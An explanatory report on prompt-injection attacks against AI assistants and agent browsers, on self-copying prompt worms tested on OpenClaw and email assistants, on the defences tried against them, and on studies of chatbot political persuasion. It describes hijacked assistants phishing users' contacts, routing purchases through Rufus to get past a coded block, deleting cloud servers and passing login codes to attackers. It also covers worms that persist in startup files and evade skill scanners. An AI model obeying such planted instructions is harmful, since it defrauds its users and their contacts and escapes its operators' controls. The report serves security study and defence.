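Likelihood in these ratings means how easy an attack is. None of the six factors measures the attack's success rate or whether criminals have tried it, so readers can infer little from the 73% about how many Gemini users were in danger. The method also counts only damage to the assistant's own user, so if a hijacked assistant cheats 50 of the user's contacts, their losses don't raise the score.

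Nassi and colleagues reported the attacks to Google on 22 February 2025 and gave it the 90 days it asked for. In a statement for the paper, Google called the techniques "theoretical", although the researchers had filmed the attacks on live products. It still treated the work as a priority. Before the paper came out in August, Google added more requests for confirmation before sensitive actions, stricter handling of links and software that tries to detect prompt injections. The researchers estimated that defences like these could reduce the risks to between very low and medium.

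SafeBreach, the security company where Yair works, returned to Gemini in June 2026 with attacks that used hostile phone notifications. Like invitations, notifications are useful to attackers because they can come from strangers, who can make one appear on someone's phone by sending a message.

In August 2026 another security company, Zenity, hijacked Gemini in Chrome, the version built into Google's browser. Notebookcheck's *Claude, Gemini, Comet* reports that in one demonstration the hijacked assistant deleted live servers in the victim's Amazon cloud account. Google's 2025 defences may have protected the apps that Nassi and colleagues had tested, but they didn't make the browser version safe.

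### Do people trust a link more when an assistant shows it?

Security companies often assume that they do. In the Malwarebytes blog post *Phishing emails are baiting your AI assistant*, Arntz (2026) quotes the software developer Apollo Raines as saying that people have learned to distrust email but "haven't learned to distrust their AI assistant". This is plausible, but neither Raines nor Arntz gives a measurement.

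Researchers could measure it with an experiment like the one at Indiana University in 2005. They could show one group a link in an email and another group the same link in an assistant's summary, then count how many people in each group enter a password. The Indiana result isn't enough to settle the question, because those students trusted a person they knew rather than an assistant.

Users may be more likely to believe a phishing message when an assistant shows it, because they asked for the summary and a fake OpenAI alert appears in the same window where a real one might. But they may also be suspicious, since a security alert is out of place in a recipe summary and many people know that assistants make mistakes. A false line that fits its surroundings, such as an extra payment in a list of the day's tasks, is probably more dangerous.

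### A phishing message to every WhatsApp contact

Atlas, a web browser with ChatGPT built in, could click, type and use the websites where its user was logged in. In October 2025, the month Atlas launched, Axios' *OpenAI's new browser sparks privacy, security concerns* (2025) warned that a malicious website could trick the browser into sending messages to someone in the user's contacts.

Zenity demonstrated a version of this on 5 August 2026 at Black Hat, a security conference in Las Vegas. The user asked Atlas to sign them up for a newsletter from a post on X. The attacker's comment under the post sent Atlas to a page the attacker controlled. Atlas then opened WhatsApp's website, read the user's contact list and sent a phishing message to every contact, according to SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking*. The safeguards that relied on the model's judgement did not prevent this.

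Poslovni dnevnik's *Koristite WhatsApp?* says Atlas could spam dozens of contacts. If an attacker hijacked 10,000 browsers and each user had 50 contacts (invented figures again), that would make 500,000 messages, each from someone the recipient knows. Hijacking that many browsers would be the hard part, because the attack works only on people who ask an AI browser to do something with a post where the attacker has left a comment. But an attacker could easily leave comments under thousands of posts.

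The demonstration didn't require a flaw in WhatsApp, which received what looked like ordinary messages from a logged-in user. Web browsers normally prevent a page on one site from reading or controlling a page on another, but an assistant that reads X and can also use WhatsApp connects the two sites.

Zenity told OpenAI about its findings in January 2026, and OpenAI acknowledged the report. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI had described a security update for Atlas that included stronger safeguards and a model newly trained against prompt injection. In August, SecurityWeek reported that the attacks still had not been patched. It said they were hard to patch because they relied on the browser's basic function of reading web pages and acting on them across the user's accounts.

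OpenAI shut Atlas down on 9 August, four days after the presentation. It had announced the closure a month earlier, so the demonstration didn't cause it. The Next Web's *OpenAI is killing its ChatGPT Atlas browser* (2026) describes the closure as part of a reorganisation in which OpenAI cut side projects to compete with Anthropic. The flaw may have played some part, because OpenAI had known about it since January, but nothing in the company's announcement suggests that.

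The closure removed the program that Zenity had tested, but OpenAI kept the features that made the attack possible. OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* directs users to a new ChatGPT desktop app, which can work in several tabs and log in to accounts, and to a ChatGPT extension for Chrome. Either may have better safeguards than Atlas had, but someone would have to repeat the attack on them to find out.

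### The purchase button

In Zenity's other Atlas demonstration, the hijacked browser went to Amazon, put items in the user's basket and changed the delivery address to the attacker's. OpenAI had prevented Atlas from clicking the final button to complete the purchase, so Atlas told Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, to place the order, and Rufus did.

The coded limit worked as OpenAI intended. It gives the same result however cleverly an attacker words a page, whereas each rewording gives the attacker another chance to get past a safeguard that relies on judgement. Zenity's *Black Hat USA*, an advance description of its talk, makes the stronger claim that limits enforced by code "beat model training every time".

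That claim is too strong, as the company's own results show. OpenAI's limit covered only one button, but Atlas could place an unwanted order in other ways. Perplexity tried to stop its AI browser, Comet, from reaching files on the user's computer, and Zenity got around the fix twice. Coded limits work only on the routes their designers thought of. They also block legitimate actions, so an Atlas user who wanted the browser to buy something had to click the button personally.

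Amazon was better placed than OpenAI to prevent the order, because every purchase on its site goes through its own systems, whichever assistant asks for it. It could hold the first order to a new address until the customer approves it. This would delay some gifts but would also work against human thieves. The approval request would have to go somewhere the hijacked assistant can't reach, such as an app on the customer's phone. Email wouldn't be enough. In Zenity's attack on Claude in Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension, the hijacked assistant watched the user's Gmail for login codes and passed them to the attacker, who used them to take over the user's Slack and X accounts.

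Those takeovers could also spread harmful content. Someone who controls a Slack or X account can message the owner's colleagues or followers without using the assistant, so switching it off would no longer stop the messages.

### How the companies responded

The companies reacted in very different ways:

| Product | Reported by | Date of report | Company's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini apps | Nassi and colleagues | 22 February 2025 | Google added defences before publication |
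| Claude in Chrome | Zenity | December 2025 and January 2026 | Anthropic classed the reports as "informative"; no patch by August |
| ChatGPT Atlas | Zenity | January 2026 | OpenAI acknowledged the report; no patch by August |
| ChatGPT page summaries | Permiso | Late April 2026 | OpenAI's first answer was "Not Reproducible"; no confirmed fix by 29 May |
| ChatGPT Workspace Agents | Zenity | 4 June 2026 | OpenAI fixed the flaw within four days |

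OpenAI quickly fixed the Workspace Agents flaw after Zenity reported it. The flaw was a missing request for confirmation, which programmers can add. The Atlas attack can't be traced to a single missing step, because the browser was supposed to read posts and use its owner's accounts.

CTech's *Israeli researchers uncover zero-click attacks targeting AI browsers* reports that some of the companies told Zenity their browsers were working as intended. That is a fair description of the design, because people choose these products to have an assistant that reads and acts. But nobody who asks for a newsletter intends to send phishing to their friends, and a company can restrict that action without giving up the whole design.

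Most of these demonstrations come from firms that sell security products, including Zenity, Permiso and SafeBreach. Zenity announced $125 million in new funding in the week of its Black Hat talk, where it said that AI companies can't patch the problem away. That message suits a firm that sells additional protection. The academic work isn't fully separate from these firms either, since Yair is from SafeBreach and his co-author Stav Cohen now leads Zenity's AI security research team.

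This casts more doubt on the firms' claims about how common or serious the danger is than on their claims that the attacks worked. The Register repeated Permiso's attack, and Google changed its products in response to the Gemini paper. But security firms have little reason to publicise attacks that failed. SecurityWeek's account of the Atlas attack gives no success rate, so the attack may have worked on every attempt or on one in fifty.

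Cohen advises people to assume that someone will hijack their assistant and to remove every permission it doesn't need. He would keep AI browsers out of important accounts, including a person's main mailbox. This would limit the damage considerably, but it would also rule out much of what people want such a browser to do. A less drastic option is to use a separate browser profile for the assistant and log in only to the accounts a task requires.

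### Attacks in real use

On 7 October 2026 the email security company Barracuda described real phishing emails aimed at both people and AI assistants, as Mascellino (2026) reported the same day in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*. Arntz describes two of them. One gave the reader a password-locked attachment and its password, and contained hidden instructions meant to influence how an assistant described the email. The other tried to get an assistant to add a false urgent task to its summary, telling the reader to change a supplier's payment details. An employee who did so could send the company's next payment to the attacker.

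These emails are good evidence that criminals are trying this attack. Arntz doesn't report that any assistant followed the instructions or that anyone lost money. He also notes that hidden text may never reach the model, depending on how the assistant's software prepares an email. Using code to remove hidden text before the model reads the email helps, but Raines warns that attackers will keep finding new ways to hide it.

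Attackers have more experience writing for email filters than for assistants. Underhill (2026), in *Million Email Phishing Campaign Uses Text Salting*, reports that Barracuda found more than a million phishing emails with added text intended to mislead AI-based security filters. These emails were meant to get past the filter and reach a person, so they don't count as attacks on assistants. But a group that already sends a million emails with text meant for one kind of AI could add a passage for another with almost no extra work.

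Criminals have also targeted assistants through skills, which are add-ons that teach an AI agent to do a new task. In August 2026 Zenity reported an active campaign that used skills to steal passwords and other login details. This campaign was further along than the phishing emails because the thieves were distributing working malware, but Zenity doesn't say that they used the agents to message anyone.

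The clearest real example of a major assistant spreading harmful links is still Grok in 2025, when scammers got it to repeat links under their advertisements. No comparable case has come to light of criminals making ChatGPT or Gemini send phishing to a user's contacts. Counting attacks from public databases can give too high a number, because some entries record demonstrations as real harm. OECD's *Critical Security Flaws in AI-Powered Browsers Enable Zero-Click Attacks and Data Breaches* (2026), an entry in a monitor of AI incidents, classes the Atlas demonstration as an incident in which harm had already happened. The entry's explanation, written by an AI system, is that the browser had spammed WhatsApp contacts.

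Real attacks could also go unnoticed. Barracuda's researchers found that traditional security systems missed malicious emails sent through a compromised account connected to an AI assistant, because the account was genuine and had passed all the usual checks (summarised in ThaiCERT's *AI-Linked Email Accounts Could Become a New Insider Threat in Organizations*). A recipient who reported such an email would probably blame a stolen password. To discover that an assistant had sent it, investigators would need a record of what the assistant had read and done beforehand.

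## OpenClaw and prompts that copy themselves from one assistant to the next

In Zenity's demonstration, the Atlas browser sent phishing messages to its user's WhatsApp contacts, and the attack ended there. If one of those contacts had an assistant that read the message and forwarded it to its own user's contacts, the attack would have become a worm. Researchers have built several such worms in the laboratory. The most detailed test used OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that people install on their own computers and connect to their chat apps.

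A self-copying prompt is a prompt injection that works in three stages. The assistant first stores the text somewhere it will look again, such as its memory, its mailbox or a file of standing instructions. When it next reads the text, it follows the instructions there, perhaps by adding a scam link to an email. It also copies the text into a message that another assistant will read. Assistants routinely save notes, follow instructions and write messages, so no single stage looks unusual. An assistant that refuses to act on the text may still store it and pass it on, so it can infect others without doing any damage itself.

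### Morris II, a worm for email assistants

Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024) built an early example in *Here Comes The AI Worm* and named it Morris II, after a worm that spread across the internet in 1988. The results here come from the paper's January 2025 revision. To avoid releasing a worm, they tested it on their own email assistant, which they built with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash model. They gave the assistant the mailboxes of 20 employees of Enron, a collapsed energy company whose emails researchers often use. Each mailbox held 100 real emails and one infected email.

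Before writing anything, the assistant searched the mailbox for related emails and gave them to the model. The attack therefore worked only if the search returned the infected email and the model both copied the email's instructions word for word and leaked some private information. When the assistant retrieved 20 emails at a time, the attack worked in about 20% of cases when the assistant wrote a reply or expanded a draft, and less often when it wrote a new email from a subject line.

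The researchers concluded that the worm would reach a new assistant about once in every five emails. This assumes that recipients use vulnerable assistants that aren't infected yet, and that the sender doesn't notice the copied instructions in the draft. The rate could be higher, because the researchers counted only exact copies, and a slightly altered copy might also have worked.

The search was a bigger obstacle than the model. In one test, the assistant retrieved 70% of the mailbox. The results included an infected email 77% of the time when it opened with a description of Enron, but only about 20% of the time when it opened with general greetings. A random selection of the same size would have included either version 70% of the time, so the greetings made the infected email much less likely to be retrieved than an average email.

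Cohen and colleagues also tested whether the instructions would survive repeated copying. They simulated 50 chains in which each assistant's email went to the next of the 20 employees. The worm kept copying itself and leaking data more than 90% of the time up to the 11th step. By the 20th, the rate had fallen to between 40% and 80%, depending on how many other emails the model received. In a comparison of four models, the rate stayed near 100% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet but fell to 64% with Gemini 1.5 Pro. In all these chains, the researchers gave the model the infected email directly, so the rates don't measure whether the assistant's search would have found it.

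All the models date from 2024. Morris II was also limited because it could change an email's content but not its recipients, so it spread only when a user emailed someone. An OpenClaw agent, by contrast, can send messages without being asked.

### The OpenClaw experiment

OpenClaw agents can run commands on their owner's computer, edit files, browse the web and post on more than 50 messaging services. They share group chats with people and with other agents. By default, the software carries out any action the model outputs without requiring the owner's approval.

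At the start of each session, OpenClaw loads several files of standing instructions into the system prompt, and the agent can edit those files. Anyone who persuades the agent to add a line to one of them has changed its system prompt. Changing Grok's system prompt required access to xAI's systems, but a stranger in a group chat may be able to change OpenClaw's.

In *AgentWorm*, first released in March, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested whether a worm could spread this way. They ran several unmodified copies of OpenClaw on one isolated computer and linked them through a simulated chat channel. One agent started out infected and had up to three attempts, of eight turns each, to infect another by talking to it. After the first message, no human took part.

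The infected agent could share a link to the attacker's web page, recommend a malicious add-on (a skill), or send the instructions directly in the chat. The researchers combined each of these three routes with three payloads, which collected information about the computer, wasted its processing power, or fetched new orders from the attacker's website. They ran every combination 50 times on each of five models, for a total of 2,250 trials.

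A trial counted as a success only if the target wrote the instructions into its startup file, carried out the payload after a restart, and then included the instructions in its answer to a routine message in a new chat. The table shows how often this happened. The last column counts only each trial's first attempt, and its bottom figure is the average across the five models.

| Model | Web page | Skill | Direct message | All routes | All routes, first attempt |
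|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 66% | 91% | 96% | 84% | 62% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 73% | 89% | 71% | 78% | 54% |
| GLM-5 | 39% | 90% | 39% | 56% | 48% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 42% | 87% | 39% | 56% | 46% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 37% | 53% | 31% | 40% | 22% |
| All five | 51% | 82% | 55% | 63% | 46% |

The worm succeeded in 63% of trials overall, ranging from 40% with Kimi to 84% with MiniMax. Repeating the request raised the success rate considerably. Kimi's rate after three tries was 40%, whereas independent tries with a 22% chance each would have given 53%. This suggests that an agent that had refused once was somewhat more likely to refuse again.

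Kimi did best partly because it checked commands a second time. It stored the instructions in 65% of trials but carried out the payload in only 48%. Some agents that refused the payload still passed the instructions on.

The worm's success depended somewhat on its payload, although the paper concludes that the payload made no difference. Success ranged from 69% for the payload that collected information to 57% for the one that fetched new instructions. Each figure comes from 750 trials, so the gap is too wide to be due to chance.

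Four of the five models were among the ten most used with OpenClaw at the time, so they suit a study of OpenClaw. But none came from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, and newer models have appeared since, so the 63% is a poor guide to how ChatGPT or Gemini would behave.

Once an agent had saved the instructions, they stayed in the startup file through five restarts in all 90 trials of this kind, and the agents carried out the payload again after most restarts.

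The researchers also ran 90 chains of infection, which they stopped after five hops. Chains averaged 4.8 hops when they spread through a skill, 4.1 through a web page, and 3.0 through direct messages. A web page or skill stays the same as agents share it, but with direct messages each agent's model had to write out the instructions again, and they became vaguer and less commanding along the way. Unless the paper says otherwise, the experiments used MiniMax, the most compliant model, so chains among more cautious agents would probably be shorter.

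### Skill marketplaces as a way in

Skills were the most effective route with every model except MiniMax. An agent installs a skill to follow its instructions, so it has little reason to question a setup step that changes its startup file. The 82% may still be too high, because the researchers list the installed skills among the parts of the experiment they prepared in advance. In real use, some agents or owners would decline to install a skill that a stranger recommended.

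OpenClaw's skills come from a marketplace called ClawHub, where anyone can publish after an automated malware scan and nobody has to review the code. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) describes a study of 98,380 public skills from two such marketplaces, which confirmed that 157, or about one in 630, were malicious. A single group imitating well-known brands was behind 54% of them. The marketplaces removed all 157 after the researchers reported them. None of these skills is known to have copied itself from agent to agent.

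Better scanning would help only partly. Zhang and colleagues also tried their worm on Hermes Agent, a separate program that checks skills against more than 65 rules before installing them. The scanner blocked the original payloads every time, but after the researchers adapted them, every adapted version passed. The worm succeeded in 57% of 60 trials, compared with 91% for the skill route on OpenClaw with the same model. Part of the drop came from another feature of Hermes, which reads the full text of a skill only when a conversation calls for it.

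A marketplace can do more once someone has identified the worm. Every infected agent in the skill route recommends the same skill, so the marketplace can stop new infections by removing it. The web page route likewise depends on a single page. Only the direct messages have no central copy to remove, and they weakened each time an agent retold them. An attacker could publish a replacement skill or page, but infected agents would keep recommending the old one unless they accepted new instructions from the attacker.

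### Written warnings, blocked commands and the sandbox

Zhang and colleagues tested several defences on four of the models, leaving out Nemotron. With no defence in place, the worm succeeded in 65% of trials on these models.

The researchers first tested written warnings in the agent's instruction files, taken from advice that OpenClaw users share online. A general reminder to be careful with links and outside messages reduced the worm's success rate to 55%. Adding a rule to treat outside content as information and never as instructions lowered it to 53%. The strictest version also told the agent never to change its instruction files at a stranger's request, but the worm still succeeded 37% of the time. The agent reads the warning and the planted instructions from the same file, and it often followed the planted ones because they were more specific.

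For skills, the attack's success rate rose from 65% to 75% when the researchers added the second warning. They attribute this to the planted text blending in with the owner's. But each figure comes from only 60 trials, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

Next they restricted the commands an agent could run, which OpenClaw can already enforce in code. This stopped every payload, so the worm's success rate was zero by the paper's definition, but the worm kept spreading. Agents stored its instructions in 75% of trials, down from 79%, and passed them on in 70%, down from 76%. The restriction didn't protect the startup file because OpenClaw edits files and runs commands with separate tools. An owner who saw only the blocked commands might think the agent was safe while it was infecting others.

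OpenClaw's sandbox stopped the worm completely. A sandbox is a sealed-off copy of the working environment that the software deletes when the session ends. An infected agent could still edit the copy of its startup file, but the change never reached the real one. The result was the same for every model, route and payload, because the sandbox didn't rely on the model's judgement.

The paper doesn't measure how much less useful the sandbox makes OpenClaw to its owner. Many people install OpenClaw to organise their files or change settings on their computer, which it can't do if its changes disappear. Owners could let it make lasting changes in one ordinary folder, as long as the startup files were somewhere else.

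Hardly anyone seems to use the sandbox, which OpenClaw leaves off by default. Zhang and colleagues examined settings files that people had published on GitHub, and the sandbox was off in all 14 active deployments and all 36 backups of real settings they found. Of the backups, 29 required a login to reach the agent, but a login doesn't stop the worm, because it arrives in messages the agent is meant to read.

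Fourteen is a very small sample. If a fifth of all deployments used the sandbox, a random sample of 14 would include none of them about 4% of the time. People who publish their settings may also be less careful than most. Even so, finding none in 50 suggests that few owners will turn the sandbox on themselves, especially when some already find approving commands by hand too tiresome. The researchers recommend turning the sandbox on by default.

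### How far a worm could spread

OpenClaw had more than 40,000 active copies in April 2026, according to the project's own figures. To estimate how many a worm might infect, Zhang and colleagues used an epidemiological model of diseases that people can catch more than once.

In each cycle of the model, an infected agent contacts k others and infects each with probability p, while owners clean a share γ of the infected agents. Early on, almost every contact is with an uninfected agent, so one infected agent becomes 1 + kp infected agents, on average, in a cycle. The equivalent continuous growth rate is ln(1 + kp) per cycle, where ln is the natural logarithm. Cleaning leaves a share 1 − γ of the infections, which is equivalent to a continuous removal rate of −ln(1 − γ).

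Let i be the share of agents that are infected. Contacts with agents that already have the worm achieve nothing, so new infections also depend on the uninfected share, 1 − i:

rate of change of i = ln(1 + kp) × i × (1 − i) − [−ln(1 − γ)] × i

The infected share stops changing when new infections and cleaning balance. Setting the rate of change to zero and dividing by i gives:

ln(1 + kp) × (1 − i) = −ln(1 − γ)

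i = 1 − [−ln(1 − γ)] / ln(1 + kp)

Suppose each agent contacts 5 others per cycle and the success rate is 40%, as with Kimi. Then kp = 5 × 0.4 = 2, and ln(1 + kp) = ln 3 ≈ 1.099. If owners clean 5% of infections per cycle, −ln(0.95) ≈ 0.051, and the infected share settles at 1 − 0.051/1.099, or about 95%. If they clean half of infections per cycle, −ln(0.5) ≈ 0.693, and the share settles at about 37%. Among 40,000 agents, roughly 38,000 would be infected at any one time in the first case and 15,000 in the second.

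The worm dies out if owners clean infections at least as fast as it creates them, which happens when γ is at least kp/(1 + kp). In this example, they would have to clean two-thirds of infected agents every cycle. The table shows how the results change with the success rate and the number of contacts.

| Contacts per cycle | Success rate | Infected share if owners clean 5% per cycle | Infected share if owners clean 50% per cycle | Cleaning per cycle that ends the worm |
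|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 84% (MiniMax) | 97% | 58% | 81% |
| 5 | 40% (Kimi) | 95% | 37% | 67% |
| 5 | 22% (Kimi, first attempt only) | 93% | 7% | 52% |
| 1 | 40% (Kimi) | 85% | Dies out | 29% |

When cleaning is slow, the worm infects nearly every agent, whichever model they use, so the success rate matters a great deal only when cleaning is fast. Kimi's 40% success rate includes trials in which the infected agent tried three times to persuade the same target. If it made only one attempt, fast cleaning would hold the worm to 7% of agents instead of 37%. Cutting contacts from five to one has an even larger effect, which is the idea behind WhatsApp's forwarding limits.

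The paper argues that cleaning alone can't prevent a large outbreak, but by its own formula, fast enough cleaning can. Whether anyone could clean that fast depends on the length of a cycle, which the model doesn't define. Cleaning two-thirds of infected agents every week might be feasible, but doing so every ten minutes would need automation. The operator of a platform assistant could automate the cleaning, as it could for planted preferences. But OpenClaw runs on its owners' computers, so no company can clean all the infected agents at once.

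The model also makes several simplifying assumptions:

- All agents use the same model and settings and have the same number of contacts.
- Any agent can meet any other, so an infected agent doesn't run out of new targets in its own group chats.
- The success rate stays the same however many times the instructions have been copied.
- A cleaned agent is immediately as vulnerable as before, and owners don't clean faster when news of the worm gets out.

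Most of these make the outbreak look worse than it would be. Owners who had just removed a worm would probably change their settings, and the marketplace would remove the skill. Ho and colleagues found only about 0.15 new hijackings for each account that phishers had hijacked, while the model with k = 5 and p = 0.40 starts with two new infections per agent in every cycle.

Zhang and colleagues also expect a real outbreak to be slower than their experiments suggest. Real chats are full of other messages, which make the attacker's text less prominent, and people may notice a strange request and step in. Some owners use stricter settings than the default. Messaging services limit the length and format of messages and moderate their content, which could cut off or remove the instructions.

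Assuming that all agents are alike can also hide a danger. Matsuoka gives an example, with invented numbers, of a network with well-connected agents and more isolated ones. An infected well-connected agent infects an average of 0.75 other well-connected agents and 0.40 isolated ones before anyone cleans it. An infected isolated agent infects an average of 0.45 other isolated agents and 0.55 well-connected ones. The worm would die out in either group alone, because each infected agent would cause fewer than one new infection there. But the groups keep reinfecting each other, and the total number of infected agents grows by about 9% per generation. A company that tested its email assistants and its coding agents separately could conclude that both were safe and still have an outbreak.

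### Restricting what an assistant can do after reading

The sandbox protects the startup file by discarding every change. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (Zha and Wang, May 2026) proposes a more selective defence that tracks where each piece of saved text came from. Zha and Wang first built worms for three open-source agent programs, which they don't name because the developers were still working on fixes. The agents in these programs automatically check for unfinished tasks at regular intervals, so an infected agent could pass the worm on without a restart or a message from anyone. The worms spread through chains of three hops, including one that crossed between different programs.

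The defence relies on four rules, all of them coded limits:

- The agent can't edit the files that define its identity and policies. Only an administrator can change them, from outside the running system.
- If text from an untrusted source has got into a file, the agent can't load that file while it still has the power to do anything risky, such as sending messages or running commands.
- Notes for long-term memory go into a waiting area. The software moves a note into trusted memory only if it fits a fixed format, comes from an allowed source and contains no instructions or permissions.
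- After reading an email, a web page or another agent's message, the agent loses its risky powers until a person approves an action or the software clears what the agent has read.

Zha and Wang prove that a worm can't complete its cycle under these rules, even if the model doesn't recognise the attack. A worm can enter the model's context only from a saved file or directly from outside. In the first case, the software refuses to load the file. In the second, the agent can read the worm but can't save it to trusted memory or send it to anyone.

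The proof depends on four assumptions. The software must control every risky action and every route by which text reaches the model. Labels that mark text as untrusted must last between sessions and stay with a file when someone renames it. The system must correctly identify which files are clean at the start. And the model must not be able to declare text safe itself. An agent with unrestricted access to its owner's computer wouldn't meet the first assumption, because it could read or write files without the software detecting it.

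The evidence that the defence works in practice is limited. Zha and Wang tested it on only one of the three programs. They report that it blocked all their attacks and let ordinary work continue, but they give no success rates for the ordinary work and hadn't yet published measurements of how much the defence slows the agent.

The last rule would also be a nuisance in an email assistant, because answering an email means reading outside text and then sending a message, which is the sequence the rule restricts. The user would have to approve each reply, or the software would have to reduce the incoming email to a few safe facts, such as a date and a time. Memory would become less useful too, since a note in the user's own words might not fit the fixed format.

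Another of their tests suggests that protecting files isn't always enough. When the researchers stopped agents from writing files but still let them send messages, the worm could still spread, though it couldn't survive a restart, because an agent can repeat a message it has just read without saving it. OpenClaw's sandbox stopped AgentWorm because that worm kept its instruction to spread in the startup file. A simpler worm that only needed each agent to forward it immediately might get past the sandbox, so the agent would also need a limit on sending.

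### No known outbreak by late 2026

No self-copying prompt is publicly known to have spread among real users' assistants by late 2026. Matsuoka, who reviewed the evidence up to 5 August, treats Morris II and AgentWorm as laboratory results and found no sign that the malicious skills had caused a self-spreading outbreak. He also describes a different kind of AI worm, which uses a language model to find and exploit software flaws in other computers, whether or not they have an AI assistant. In 15 experiments, each lasting a week, on an isolated network of 33 deliberately vulnerable machines, it copied itself to an average of 20. This worm has not spread outside the laboratory either.

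In June 2026, OpenAI found self-copying injections that worked on its own models. It was training GPT-5.6 against GPT-Red, an automated attacker, according to CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026). OpenAI had told GPT-Red to look for injections that would make a model repeat them where others could read them. GPT-Red-style attackers found versions that spread through emails and files with GPT-5.4-mini, and an attacker based on GPT-5.5 found one that spread through Slack with GPT-5.5 as the target. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) reports that OpenAI published the findings on 25 September and said it had seen no effects outside simulated tools.

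These examples are a useful addition to AgentWorm because they involve models from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. They show that such attacks are possible but not how often they succeed. OpenAI now includes self-copying among the attacker's goals when it trains new models, which should make them more resistant. It credits GPT-Red with a sixfold drop in failures on its hardest test of direct prompt injection, although that figure isn't specific to text that copies itself.

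In *I'm Worried About a Prompt Injection Worm*, a forecast from August, the security writer Miessler (2026) thinks attackers may have already collected email addresses and other ways to reach people's assistants. He expects them to strike once enough people let AI read their messages, perhaps in late 2026 or early 2027. He gives no evidence that anyone has such a plan. But the model of AgentWorm's spread supports his point about timing, because a message to someone without an assistant can't spread the worm. If only one in ten of an agent's contacts has a vulnerable assistant, contacting five people per cycle reaches only half a vulnerable assistant on average.

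Miessler also explains why a thief might not want a large outbreak. If a worm published everyone's data at once, people would notice within hours and change their passwords, but a thief who quietly used a few stolen passwords could go undetected for months. A scammer or propagandist has less reason to hold back, because their messages take effect as soon as people read them.

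## How far a hijacked assistant could change opinions

A propagandist who takes over an assistant still has to change people's minds. The closest test so far is a field experiment by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. For eight weeks, a chatbot secretly argued against its users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. This shifted their opinions by the equivalent of about 1 percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation shifted them by 21 points.

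### The eight-week experiment

The researchers randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. One used the modified chatbot, and another used an ordinary one. The third also used an ordinary chatbot but then had one conversation in which the chatbot openly tried to change their minds. The modified chatbot behaved much like an assistant with a line about a single political subject added to its system prompt.

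The percentage points refer to a question with two possible answers. An effect of 1 point means that about one more person in every 100 ended up on the chatbot's side than would have otherwise. Velez and colleagues also report the effects in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary. The covert effect was 0.034 standard deviations and the open effect was 0.36, about 11 times as large. This ratio is smaller than 21 to 1, partly because the 1 is rounded.

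It is hard to measure such a small effect precisely with 3,160 people. If the three groups were equal in size, each had about 1,050 people, and a simple comparison of two groups would have a margin of error of about 0.085 standard deviations. The true covert effect could be zero, or it could be more than three times the estimate, although adjusting for people's earlier answers would narrow this range. The open effect is about four times the margin of error, so it is clearly real.

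The covert chatbot also had to rely on users to bring up the policy. The 1 point is an average for the whole group, which presumably includes people who never mentioned it. If only a tenth of them did, the chatbot could have moved those people by 10 points and everyone else by nothing. If they all discussed the policy often, the arguments had little effect. The first case would be much better for a hijacker, who could instruct an assistant to raise the subject itself. But when Grok began bringing up South Africa unprompted in 2025, users noticed the same day.

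### When the chatbot argues openly

Other experiments confirm that chatbots can persuade people who debate with them. The largest is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*. In it, 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 language models and rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after. On average, they moved 9.4 points further towards the model's side than people who had no persuasive conversation. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points.

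These points measure something different from the 21 in the eight-week study. Average agreement can rise by 9 points when many people become a little less sure of their view, even if none of them changes sides.

An assistant's knowledge about people may do little to help a hijacker persuade them. In the 2025 experiments, giving the model personal information added only about 0.4 points. Telling it to use plenty of facts and evidence worked better than any other strategy the researchers tried. Conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a single 200-word message, which puts the message's effect at around 7 points. The message's effect is more relevant to a hijacked assistant that writes to its user's contacts, but 7 points is probably too high for that case because the researchers paid people to take part.

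*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) tested chatbots during real election campaigns. The study randomly assigned more than 2,300 Americans to talk to a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. After about six minutes, the pro-Harris chatbot had moved likely Trump voters' preferences 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, according to AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*. The pro-Trump chatbot moved Harris supporters a little over two points towards him.

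Smithsonian Magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs* reports that chatting with an AI bot shifted opinions by about ten points in Canada and Poland, and by 10 to 14 points in a smaller American experiment on legalising psychedelics. Opinions moved least on the US presidential race, possibly because Americans had already heard a great deal about Harris and Trump. For comparison, Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, put the effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one point.

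The newest large study compares AI with skilled people. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, who weren't told whether they were talking to a human or an AI. On political issues, AI raised agreement by about 13 points compared with a chat about something non-political. The human persuaders did worse, even though most of them competed for prizes of up to £1,000:

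| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect, in points | AI's lead, with 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 (2.5 to 5.7) |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |

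The AI's main advantage was the amount it could write. It averaged 294 words per reply and answered almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it tied with the coached debaters. A hijacked assistant that sends short chat messages might therefore argue no better than a skilled human debater, but it could argue with thousands of people at once.

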